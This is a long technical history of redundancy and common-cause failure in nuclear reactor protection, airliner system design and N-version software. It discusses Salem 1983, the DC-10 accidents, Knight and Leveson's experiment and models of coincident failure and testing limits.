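To qualify an isolation device for an instrument circuit, engineers subject its non-safety side to short circuits, broken connections, and the highest voltage and current that a fault could plausibly produce. They check that the safety side keeps working. Suitable devices include optical links and certain amplifiers and relays.

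IEEE (2018) explains that the 1992 edition reduced some distances after industry tests of faults that start inside the cables. Those tests show how far apart cables must be when one overheats, but a burning wall seal or pool of oil gives off much more heat. The standard also leaves others to decide which circuits count as redundant, so a plant can correctly separate every cable identified as redundant and still miss one that it needs. An international counterpart, IEC 60709, followed in 1981. Its later edition, IEC (2018), likewise covers physical separation and electrical isolation but not faults that spread through communication.

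The NRC dealt with larger fires in Appendix R to 10 CFR 50, which it published in November 1980. Plants that were operating before 1979 had to keep one set of the equipment needed for shutdown free of fire damage. Where redundant cables or equipment shared a fire area outside the containment building, a plant could normally protect them in one of three ways:

- a barrier between them that can withstand fire for three hours
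- more than 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, together with fire detectors and automatic suppression
- a one-hour barrier around one set, again with detectors and automatic suppression

A plant that could do none of these needed another way to shut down that did not depend on the area. The two weaker forms of separation both replace some of the distance or wall thickness with detectors and sprinklers, which are active equipment and can fail.

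### The argument over failure to trip

Distance and barriers do not help if two channels contain the same defect. In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, pointed out that a common-cause failure could disable the protection system and prevent a trip. When a trip fails during a disturbance that operators expect in a plant's life, such as a pump failure, engineers call it an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). If the control rods stay out, the pressure can rise far enough to rupture the cooling system or distort the valves of the emergency cooling system. NRC's *Issue 75* warns that the core could melt as a result.

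The industry replied that this was too unlikely to justify more equipment. Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Chauncey Starr of UCLA compared the chance of a serious reactor accident to that of an airliner crashing into Yankee Stadium during a World Series game. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission set a goal that ATWS should cause serious consequences outside the plant less than once in 10 million reactor-years. Lochbaum reports that some thought existing designs already did much better, while others put the failure rate as high as once in 1,000 years.

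Common-cause failure can account for much of this difference of more than 10,000 times. Suppose a breaker fails once in 10,000 demands and the reactor needs to trip eight times a year, the average number of scrams in 1980. If the two breakers fail independently, both fail once in 100 million demands, or about once in 12 million years, which meets the goal even if every such failure leads to a disaster. If one breaker failure in ten also disables the other breaker, both fail once in 100,000 demands, or once in 12,500 years. The industry could therefore have underestimated how often both breakers fail by a factor of 1,000, even if its figure for each breaker was right.

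Operating experience could not settle the matter, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens less than once in 10 million years would take about 30 million reactor-years without one. Experience could only show that an estimate was too low, and there were already signs of this. Reactors had failed to scram at Kahl in Germany in 1963 and at Hanford in Washington State in 1970. In March 1977 the journal of the utilities' research institute ran an article subtitled "Impact of a Nonproblem", which suggested leaving such failures out of the statistics and argued that one "need not rely on data alone". Leaving out a failure is reasonable when nobody uses the design involved any more. But the same shared weakness can appear in a different design, and leaving out every case removes the best evidence of how often that happens.

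In 1978 the NRC relaxed the goal to once in a million reactor-years, but the dispute continued. The NRC did not claim to have a better estimate than the industry's. In a letter after the failures at Salem, it wrote that it had kept working on the problem because it recognised substantial uncertainties in the industry's calculations.

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry unit 3 initiated a manual scram, and 76 of the 185 control rods did not go fully in. After a second attempt, 59 were still not fully in, and after a third, 47. An automatic scram inserted them all nearly 15 minutes after the first attempt. Each of the 185 rods had its own piston, but the pistons for half the rods discharged their water into the same volume of pipe and tank. A blockage there was the likely cause, though investigators never proved it.

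### Salem, February 1983

Unit 1 at Salem, in New Jersey, had two trip breakers, either of which could shut the reactor down. On 22 February 1983, the plant lost an electrical supply while switching between transformers. A cooling pump stopped, and the pressure rose until two relief valves opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand. The NRC found that the investigation before the plant restarted focused on the manual trip and a related event. Investigators missed that the automatic system had already signalled a trip and neither breaker had opened, although control room indications and computer data showed this.

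On 25 February, with the reactor at 12 per cent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system again sent a valid signal, and both breakers again stayed closed. Operators shut the reactor down with the manual trip 25 seconds later, according to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). NRC inspectors discovered the earlier failure the next day. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes this as the first time an American commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. The low power on both occasions prevented any damage. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*).

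The sensors and logic had worked, but the undervoltage attachments had failed. These are small mechanisms that, according to the NRC, turn the loss of an electrical signal into a movement that opens the breaker. Poor maintenance had worn them and, according to Lochbaum, turned the lubricant into something like glue. Both breakers had the same mechanism and maintenance, so the second gave little protection if the first failed. The NRC had written to plants about related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

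The attachment was electrically fail-safe, because losing power should have opened the breaker, but a stuck mechanical part could keep the breaker closed even with the power off. Railway engineers had already faced the same problem with relay contacts that weld together.

The manual trip worked because it also energised a second coil, the shunt trip, which forces the breaker open. The automatic signal did not reach that coil. In July 1983 the NRC required plants built by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox to connect the two. A shunt trip needs power to work, so on its own it is less fail-safe than an undervoltage attachment. Using both makes the breaker more reliable because they fail for different reasons. According to NRC records, plants also had to test the two devices independently, test equipment after maintenance, and find out why a reactor had tripped before restarting it. They also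 had to confirm that their paperwork classed every part needed for a trip as safety equipment. IEEE 279 was little help here because its definition of a protection system ended at the input terminals of devices such as these breakers.

### The rule of 1984

On 26 June 1984 the NRC adopted 10 CFR 50.62, which requires plants to have equipment that can limit the damage if the trip system fails. The requirements depend on the type of reactor, and some plants must also have a second way to insert the rods.

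| Reactor | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| All pressurised water reactors | Automatic start of auxiliary feedwater and automatic turbine trip, diverse from the trip system |
| Those by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox | In addition, a diverse scram system that cuts power to the rods |
| Boiling water reactors | A diverse system for inserting the rods, automatic trip of the recirculation pumps, and a system to inject boron |

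In a pressurised water reactor, a failed reactor trip is most dangerous when the steam generators lose their water supply, because they can no longer remove the reactor's heat. Tripping the turbine saves the remaining water, and auxiliary feedwater replaces what boils away. The NRC did not require a second scram system at Westinghouse plants, where calculations gave lower peak pressures and the cost was harder to justify.

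In a boiling water reactor, stopping the recirculation pumps slows the flow through the core, so more of the water turns to steam. Steam is worse than liquid water at slowing neutrons down, and the chain reaction needs slow neutrons, so the power falls within seconds. Boron, which absorbs neutrons, can then shut the reactor down completely without control rods.

The new equipment for starting feedwater, tripping the turbine and inserting rods must differ from the trip system from the sensor's output onwards. It can therefore use the same sensors, which kept the cost down, but a false reading common to all of them could defeat both systems. At Salem the sensors worked but the breakers failed, so a separate way of cutting the power would have dropped the rods.

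In 2003 the NRC concluded that the rule had reduced risk at a reasonable cost. Lochbaum, usually a critic of weak regulation, classed it as over-regulation. He pointed out that scrams at the average reactor had fallen from eight in 1980 to fewer than two a year by 1992 for reasons unrelated to the rule, and that the orders issued after Browns Ferry and Salem had already made scrams more reliable. The rule still gave plants some protection against a shared fault that nobody had yet found, which those orders could not correct, although they did address known faults and fewer scrams meant fewer chances for one to fail.

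## Aviation chooses redundancy over a separate shutdown system, 1940s to 1988

A train can stop and a reactor can shut down, but an airliner in flight has no safe state. Without engines it can only glide for a while, and without working flight controls it may not stay upright. A pilot can safely switch off some systems, such as the autopilot in clear weather, but someone or something has to fly the aircraft until it lands. Designers therefore have to keep the essential functions working when equipment fails, which they do mainly through redundancy.

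"Fail-safe" therefore means something different in aviation than in rail. A railway relay is fail-safe if its likely failures stop the train, whereas an aircraft system is fail-safe if no single failure in it is catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, calls the aim "continued safe flight and landing", which its *System Design and Analysis* (1988) defines as controlled flight to a suitable airport and a landing there, possibly with emergency procedures and some damage, but without exceptional pilot skill or strength.

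Airliners do carry some equipment that resembles a protection system, such as the ground proximity warning, which sounds when the aircraft is too close to the terrain. The pilot still has to act on it. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) classed the warning as a non-essential function because losing it does not by itself put the aircraft in serious danger. Nuclear rules, by contrast, treat protection equipment as vital because of what could happen if it were unavailable when needed.

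### From single faults to fail-safe design

For years the FAA judged aircraft systems by a "single fault" criterion. It later called the name a misnomer, because manufacturers also had to consider hidden and consequential faults. An unnoticed failure of a standby pump is a hidden fault. If a burst pipe sprays fluid over another system's electrical box and disables it, the second failure is a consequential fault.

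As systems became more complex and performed more critical functions, the FAA revised the rule in 1970 to cover multiple faults. Manufacturers also had to consider whether losing two separate systems with different functions at once would be dangerous, even if the aircraft could cope with losing either one alone.

The fail-safe design concept starts from the assumption that any single element, component or connection can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. The result must not be catastrophic. The designer then considers further failures during the same flight, including hidden ones. The current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives eleven design principles for achieving this, almost unchanged since 1988:

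- designed integrity and quality, including limits on how long a part may stay in service
- redundancy or backup systems, such as two or more engines or hydraulic systems
- isolation or segregation, so that the failure of one item does not cause the failure of another
- proven reliability, so that several independent failures are unlikely on one flight
- warning or indication of failures
- procedures for the crew to follow after a failure
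- checkability, meaning that staff can check a component's condition
- limits on the effects of a failure, including the ability to sustain damage
- a designed failure path, which directs the effects of a failure to where they do least harm
- safety margins for conditions that nobody defined or foresaw
- tolerance of foreseeable errors in design, testing, manufacture, operation and maintenance

The FAA considers a single principle seldom adequate on its own. For instance, a second hydraulic system adds little safety if it runs through the same space as the first, or if nobody finds out that it has failed.

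### Where one in a billion comes from

These principles do not settle how unlikely a dangerous combination of failures has to be. British officials worked out a figure in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. According to the FAA, they reasoned as follows:

1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10 per cent of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so all system failures together should cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour.
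3. An aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults caused it. The original Concorde standard stopped at the second step and limited the total. Adding up every hazard took a lot of work, so the officials took the third step as a shortcut and included it in the British airworthiness requirements. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982.

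Officials derived the limit from an order-of-magnitude figure, a rough estimate and an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, every condition would pass, but their combined probability would be three times what the officials intended.

Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time, which fits the FAA's description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one not expected during the life of all aircraft of a type. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents, but real designs presumably do better because many conditions are much less likely than the limit allows.

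As with reactor trips, testing cannot confirm the figure, because that would take about 3 billion hours without an occurrence, or 33 times the total lifetime hours of that fleet. Manufacturers have to calculate it from the failure rates of parts, but component data are too imprecise for an accurate answer. The FAA therefore writes "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and now accepts results within a factor of three.

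The calculation also leaves out anything that has no failure rate. In 1982 the FAA knew of no valid way to estimate the probability of mistakes in specifications or software, and it thought it inappropriate to assign probabilities to human error in a design analysis. A result of 10⁻⁹ therefore covers only combinations of hardware failures under stated assumptions. The FAA does not use it as a goal for the accident rate, and does not accept it as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. The British did not allow any single failure to have catastrophic results, however improbable the failure was.

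### Landing in fog

Automatic landing was apparently the first aircraft function that had to meet a numerical safety target. Britain had a strong reason to develop it because winter fog could close Heathrow for days, and the government had set up a Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945–46. According to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*, the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, wanted fewer than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings. The Board was reluctant to write arbitrary rules for something so new. Its requirements still existed only as technical notes and working drafts in 1968, according to *Autolanding and Safety* (1968).

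If an autopilot fails in clear weather, it can disconnect and the pilot can land by eye. In thick fog, just above the runway, the pilot may have no time to take over and nothing to see, so disconnecting is no longer safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours, and the part of the landing where it must not fail lasts 30 seconds. The chance of a failure in those 30 seconds is about 8 in a million, more than 80 times the target. A single autopilot would have to average 83,000 hours between failures to meet the target. With two independent autopilots, the chance that both fail in those 30 seconds is about 7 in 100 billion, far below the target, if the second takes over instantly when the first fails.

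Shared failures change this result, as they did for the boiler trips. If 1 per cent of failures disable both autopilots, the chance of losing both is about 8 in 100 million, which is most of the allowance. If 10 per cent do, the chance is eight times the allowance.

Comparing two simple autopilots is also not enough to meet the target, because a difference between them does not show which one is wrong. British manufacturers solved this in two ways. Hawker Siddeley's Trident, built for British European Airways, had a triplex system, in which three channels worked at once. If one channel differed from the other two, switches disconnected it.

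The Vickers VC10, which the long-haul airline BOAC flew, had a duplicate-monitored system, with two autopilots that each had their own comparison equipment. If an autopilot disagreed with its comparison equipment during a landing, that autopilot disconnected and the other took over. According to Lumsden, the designers at Elliott Brothers kept the two autopilots separate by giving each its own power supply, its own circuits from the pilots' control panels and its own inputs to the units that moved the control surfaces.

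The airlines introduced automatic landing in stages. On 10 June 1965, 80 passengers on a Trident flight into Heathrow were the first in scheduled service to experience an automatic flare, in which the autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown (*Ear-to-ground* (1965)). A duplex system was enough for this because the pilot could see the runway and was ready to take over. By 1972 the Trident had approval to land automatically in conditions too poor for an ordinary landing.

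The VC10 never reached that stage in airline service. When its first autopilot disconnected, the second was often slightly out of step, and the jolt as it took over made it disconnect too. Separate wiring and power supplies did not help, because the changeover spread the failure. The monitors also disconnected autopilots that had nothing seriously wrong with them. The aircraft gained certification for moderately low visibility in 1969, but the rate of false disconnections stayed too high for thick fog. British Airways, BOAC's successor, gave up automatic landing on the VC10 in 1973. Lumsden thinks this was largely because the aircraft's routes seldom needed it. The duplicate-monitored system was expected to be lighter and cheaper than a triplex one, but the difference turned out to be small.

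The VC10 trials also showed why a designer cannot prove such a target by flying. The first phase included just over 150 automatic touchdowns, but proving the target would have taken about 30 million without an accident. The manufacturers instead predicted performance by simulation and checked the predictions with test flights. Flying was still necessary, because the third aircraft tested floated too far along the runway before touching down. A second autopilot with the same program would not have prevented this, and the engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to allow for aerodynamic differences between individual aircraft.

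### Redundant controls lost together

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which entered service in 1971, had three engines, including one in the tail, and three hydraulic systems to power the flight controls. In two accidents, damage to one part of the aircraft disabled redundant equipment.

On 3 March 1974, about ten minutes after a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris, an improperly locked cargo door came off. The air rushed out of the hold, but the cabin above was still at full pressure. The FAA explains that the cabin floor had no pressure relief vents there, so it collapsed into the hold and severed the control cables that ran through the floor beams to the tail. The pilots could no longer control the pitch, and the aircraft crashed into a forest, killing all 346 people on board.

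In conclusions that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, the investigators described the redundancy of the flight controls as "apparent" because all the cables ran beneath the floor. The danger was already known, because another DC-10 had lost a cargo door near Windsor, Ontario, in 1972 and landed safely. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, attributes the different outcomes to the load on the floor, which was light at Windsor and heavy at Paris. The Windsor aircraft had the same weakness, but the investigators found that no effective correction had followed.

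On 19 July 1989, the tail engine's fan disk burst on United Airlines Flight 232. Debris damaged all three hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together in the tail (FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*). Investigators found titanium alloy on the severed lines of systems 1 and 3 in the right half of the horizontal tail, according to Code7700's *Case Study United Airlines 232*. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, 44 minutes after the failure, but crashed while trying to land. The National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* records 111 deaths among the 296 people on board.

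If each hydraulic system failed independently once in 10,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. This calculation would be correct for leaking seals and worn pumps, but it doesn't account for how often an engine bursts or where the fragments go.

After Paris, regulators required large airliners to have vents or stronger floors, so that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold would not collapse the cabin floor. After Sioux City, McDonnell Douglas added a shutoff valve to one hydraulic system. If the lines in the tail break, the valve keeps fluid for controls further forward, so the pilots have some control even though the tail surfaces no longer respond normally. Moving all the lines out of reach of every possible fragment would have been difficult.

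Current FAA guidance includes analyses meant to find such weaknesses. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers check, area by area, whether a fault in one aircraft system could damage neighbouring systems. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that an event such as a tyre burst, a fire or a bird strike could damage at once.

### The circulars of 1982 and 1988

The FAA set out its approach to system safety in Advisory Circular 25.1309-1 in September 1982 and replaced that circular with 25.1309-1A in June 1988. Both are guidance rather than regulations. The 1982 edition classified functions as non-essential, essential or critical. The 1988 edition classified failure conditions instead, which makes it easier to treat different failures of the same system differently. For example, losing an engine display may be a minor problem, while a display that misleads the crew without warning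 may be much worse.

| Function in 1982 | Severity in 1988 | Effect of failure | Permitted probability | Approximate rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential | Minor | No significant reduction in safety | Probable | Above 10⁻⁵ |
| Essential | Major | Less safety margin, or a crew less able to cope | Improbable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Critical | Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

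The permitted probabilities for major failure conditions, the middle class, spanned a factor of 10,000. The 1988 edition therefore told manufacturers to agree with the FAA on a probability for each major condition, with lower probabilities for more severe ones. European authorities already had a separate "hazardous" class between major and catastrophic, which the FAA added in 2024.

In 1982 the FAA reported that the most common difficulty with the calculations it received was how they treated events that were not independent. Some analyses counted one failure in two places and multiplied its probability by itself. Others left out a shared cause, such as a loss of electrical power, hydraulic power or cooling.

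Yet the same circular cited dual control cables and triple or quadruple hydraulic systems as examples that would not necessarily need a quantitative analysis. Dual cables and triple hydraulics closely match the equipment lost at Paris and Sioux City. The FAA did expect a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out the effect of each component's failure. But such an analysis can miss an event outside the system, and a quantitative analysis that assumed independent failures would have missed it too.

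The 1988 edition was more explicit, listing bursting rotating parts, pressure differences, local fires and leaking fluids among the events that could disable several channels at once. The FAA published it thirteen months before the Sioux City crash, but a new circular did not by itself change the design of aircraft already in service.

It also barred manufacturers from relying on scheduled checks to find hidden failures if a practical and reliable monitor could warn the crew when a failure happened. Such a monitor reduces the time a fault stays hidden, which is an important factor in the two-item formula.

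The rule on single failures became stricter too. In 1982 the FAA would "not usually" accept that a catastrophic condition caused by a single fault was extremely improbable. In 1988 it told designers to assume that any single element could fail "regardless of its probability". It allowed an exception only where any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur, and a long record without that failure was not enough to qualify.

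Engine bursts now fall under a separate regulation, which requires designers to minimise the danger but not to make every burst survivable. The 1988 calculations excluded software because the FAA did not think it feasible to assess the number or kind of errors left in a finished program. It instead referred manufacturers to separate guidance on how to develop and check software.

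## Whether two programs can fail independently, 1978 to 2012

By the 1980s, engineers in all three industries were replacing relays, cables and analogue circuits with computers. Redundant computers that run the same program share any mistake in it, so a voter that compares their outputs cannot detect a wrong answer that they all give.

From the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) promoted N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, computers run them all at once, and a voter selects the majority answer. Avizienis conjectured that teams working separately would seldom make errors that coincide. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both fail on one in a million. Some supporters argued that each version would then need less testing than a single program, and one suggestion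 was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested statistically whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places even when they work alone. Of the 27 versions, John Knight's students at the University of Virginia wrote nine and Nancy Leveson's students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen.

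The program was a small piece of an anti-missile system. It read a set of radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version.

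Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program. The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But several often failed on the same input:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
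| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs. If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would lead us to expect about 126 such inputs. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation expected under independence and got 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

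About half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 of those cases too. Experience and working at separate universities did little to prevent shared mistakes. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others, and every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities.

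The experiment rejected independence, but combining separate versions still improved reliability. An average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40, averaged over all possible trios. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1. For a pair chosen at random, the table implies about 13 joint failures in a million, so roughly 2 per cent of one version's failures coincided with a failure of the other. That is similar to a low beta factor for hardware, whereas two copies of one program would have a beta of 100 per cent. Results varied widely around these averages, however, and some trios were less reliable than some single versions.

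### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* in 1990.

Critics mainly objected that the students had followed a casual process, and that the rigorous one developed at UCLA would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. In one of Kelly's experiments, the average version failed on 27 per cent of inputs, though he may have deliberately chosen difficult ones. They also pointed out that nobody had shown in a controlled experiment that a stricter process reduces joint failures.

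Avizienis and Lyu cited a later UCLA study of six versions, in which only one pair of faults among 82 was identical before acceptance. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the published papers did not report a test of independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and dictated many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson argued that this made the versions nearly the same design, so the study left little room for the diversity whose value it was meant to show.

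The critics also called the Virginia and California programs too small. They averaged 554 lines, which is tiny by industrial standards, but the UCLA program was also tiny, at 1,288 lines. This answers the objection as far as comparing the experiments goes, but it doesn't show whether large programs written by professionals behave the same way. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other applications.

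Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger for railways than for aircraft. If two versions out of three fail but give different wrong answers, the voter can detect that no two answers match and take no action. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system does not do its job. They were right for an aircraft in flight, but a railway can often stop trains when versions disagree. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways had signals turn red if two separately written programs gave different results. Such a system is dangerous only if both programs wrongly permit a movement.

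The best support for the original result came from a NASA-led group that included Kelly himself. Its study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 versions from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the group ran 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, although voting among three versions cut the average failure rate about thirtyfold. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared a newer set of versions with NASA's and still called the correlation of faults debatable.

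### When some inputs are harder than others

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already explained how separately written programs could fail together even if the teams had no contact. They imagined all the programmers who might write a version, and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose version would fail on input x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

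For one known input, two separately written versions fail together with probability θ(x)². Independence holds here, because one team's mistake does not affect the other's. In service, though, nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

chance that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

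The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Otherwise, an input on which one version fails is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose 99 per cent of inputs are easy and no version ever fails on them, while the other 1 per cent are hard and 10 per cent of versions fail on any given one. An average version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. But two versions both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, and only 1 per cent of inputs are hard, so the actual rate is one in 10,000. In the next table, a single version's reliability stays the same and only the concentration of difficulty changes.

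| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | One version fails | Both versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, every version fails on the same inputs, so a second version adds no protection. A designer could not work out which row applies by testing a single version, however thoroughly.

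Eckhardt and Lee worked out a longer example with a spread of difficulties they thought plausible. They needed seventeen versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five under the independence formula. Adding versions can even do harm, because if most programmers would get a certain input wrong, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The model explains why joint failures happen but does not predict how many a new system will have. Measuring θ would require many independent versions of the same program, which is practical only in an experiment. The model also describes averages over all the versions people might write, while a regulator has to approve two particular versions.

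### Making the versions different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from one population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If method A has difficulty θA and method B has difficulty θB, then

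chance that both fail = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, separate versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If method B in the earlier example has its own hard inputs, also 1 per cent of the total, the rate of joint failure depends on how far the two hard classes overlap. If they don't overlap, the versions never fail together. If they overlap by half, the versions fail together once in 20,000 inputs, which is half as often as when both use the same method. To match the one-in-a-million rate that independence would give, and that early supporters expected, the classes can share no more than one hard input in a hundred. Different methods are therefore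 likely to help, but they must differ greatly to reach that rate.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that the covariance was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They think nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They also warn that the second method can be so much worse than the first that two versions written with the better method would be safer than one version from each. Airbus chose separately written programs for its fly-by-wire aircraft, while Boeing decided against them for the 777.

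Cost used to be a major objection, since N versions cost roughly N times as much to write. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. These versions can still fail together on inputs that are hard for all of them. Several programs from one model resemble programs from teams using the same method, and adding a second model helps only to the extent that its programs fail on different inputs.

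### How much testing would be enough

If no formula can give the reliability of a pair of programs, the obvious alternative is to build the system and test it. Suppose it runs for t hours without failing. A system with failure rate λ would do so by luck with probability e^(−λt). To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 1 per cent, which gives

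t = 4.6 ÷ λ

The same multiplier applies to a protection system that acts only on demand. Littlewood and colleagues give the first three results in this table, and the last follows from the formula.

| Claim, with 99 per cent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 hours | 46,000 hours, or 5 years |
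| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |

Engineers completed a test of this kind on the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. A reactor seldom needs to trip, so testers can simulate more demands in months than the plant will ever produce. Flight controls work continuously and have a far stricter reliability target, which testing cannot demonstrate. Keeping protection separate from control therefore makes the protection system easier to test, a practical advantage that the nuclear rules of 1971 did not mention.

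Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran a single unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Correcting faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward does not help either. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves reliability less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses test data from a command and control system. The total test time was 22 times the average interval to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. A correction can also introduce a new fault,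 and the only sure way to find out is to start the long test again.

Testers can measure a modest failure rate for each version, but multiplying those rates to get the system's failure rate assumes that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that checking this assumption takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Independence would predict a joint failure once in 10 billion hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures, so the testers would believe the system about a thousand times safer than it is. An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence for programs that fail fairly often, but no experiment of practical length can confirm it at a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

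Faster computers have eased part of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that simulation had made very long tests practical, but the results then depend on a realistic simulator and a correct program for checking the answers. They also argued that certification should not ignore numbers just because nobody can demonstrate them, since an honest calculation that shows little ground for confidence helps whoever must decide whether to accept the risk.

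### A second channel that may be perfect

In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby of SRI International, an American research institute, published an argument that avoids multiplying two failure rates. It concerns a protection system with two channels, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will have some faults. Channel B is so simple that it may have none that could ever make it fail on a demand, and in this sense it is possibly perfect. Let p be the probability that A fails on a demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect. Then

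chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ p × q

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so every system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Those two events are independent once p and q are known, because a hard demand can make A more likely to fail but cannot change whether B contains a fault. Their probabilities can therefore be multiplied, even though difficulty ruled out multiplying two failure rates. The result is an upper limit because an imperfect B may not fail every time A does.

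If program A fails once in 10,000 demands and program B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most once in a million demands. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take 4.6 million tests without a failure. Showing A's failure rate takes 46,000 such tests, and the evidence for B comes from proof and inspection.

The argument therefore favours a simple second channel. An engineer can examine every case in a program that compares one pressure with one limit, and may reasonably believe that it has no faults. Nobody could reasonably believe that of a large program, so q would be close to 1 and the formula would give a result little better than p alone.

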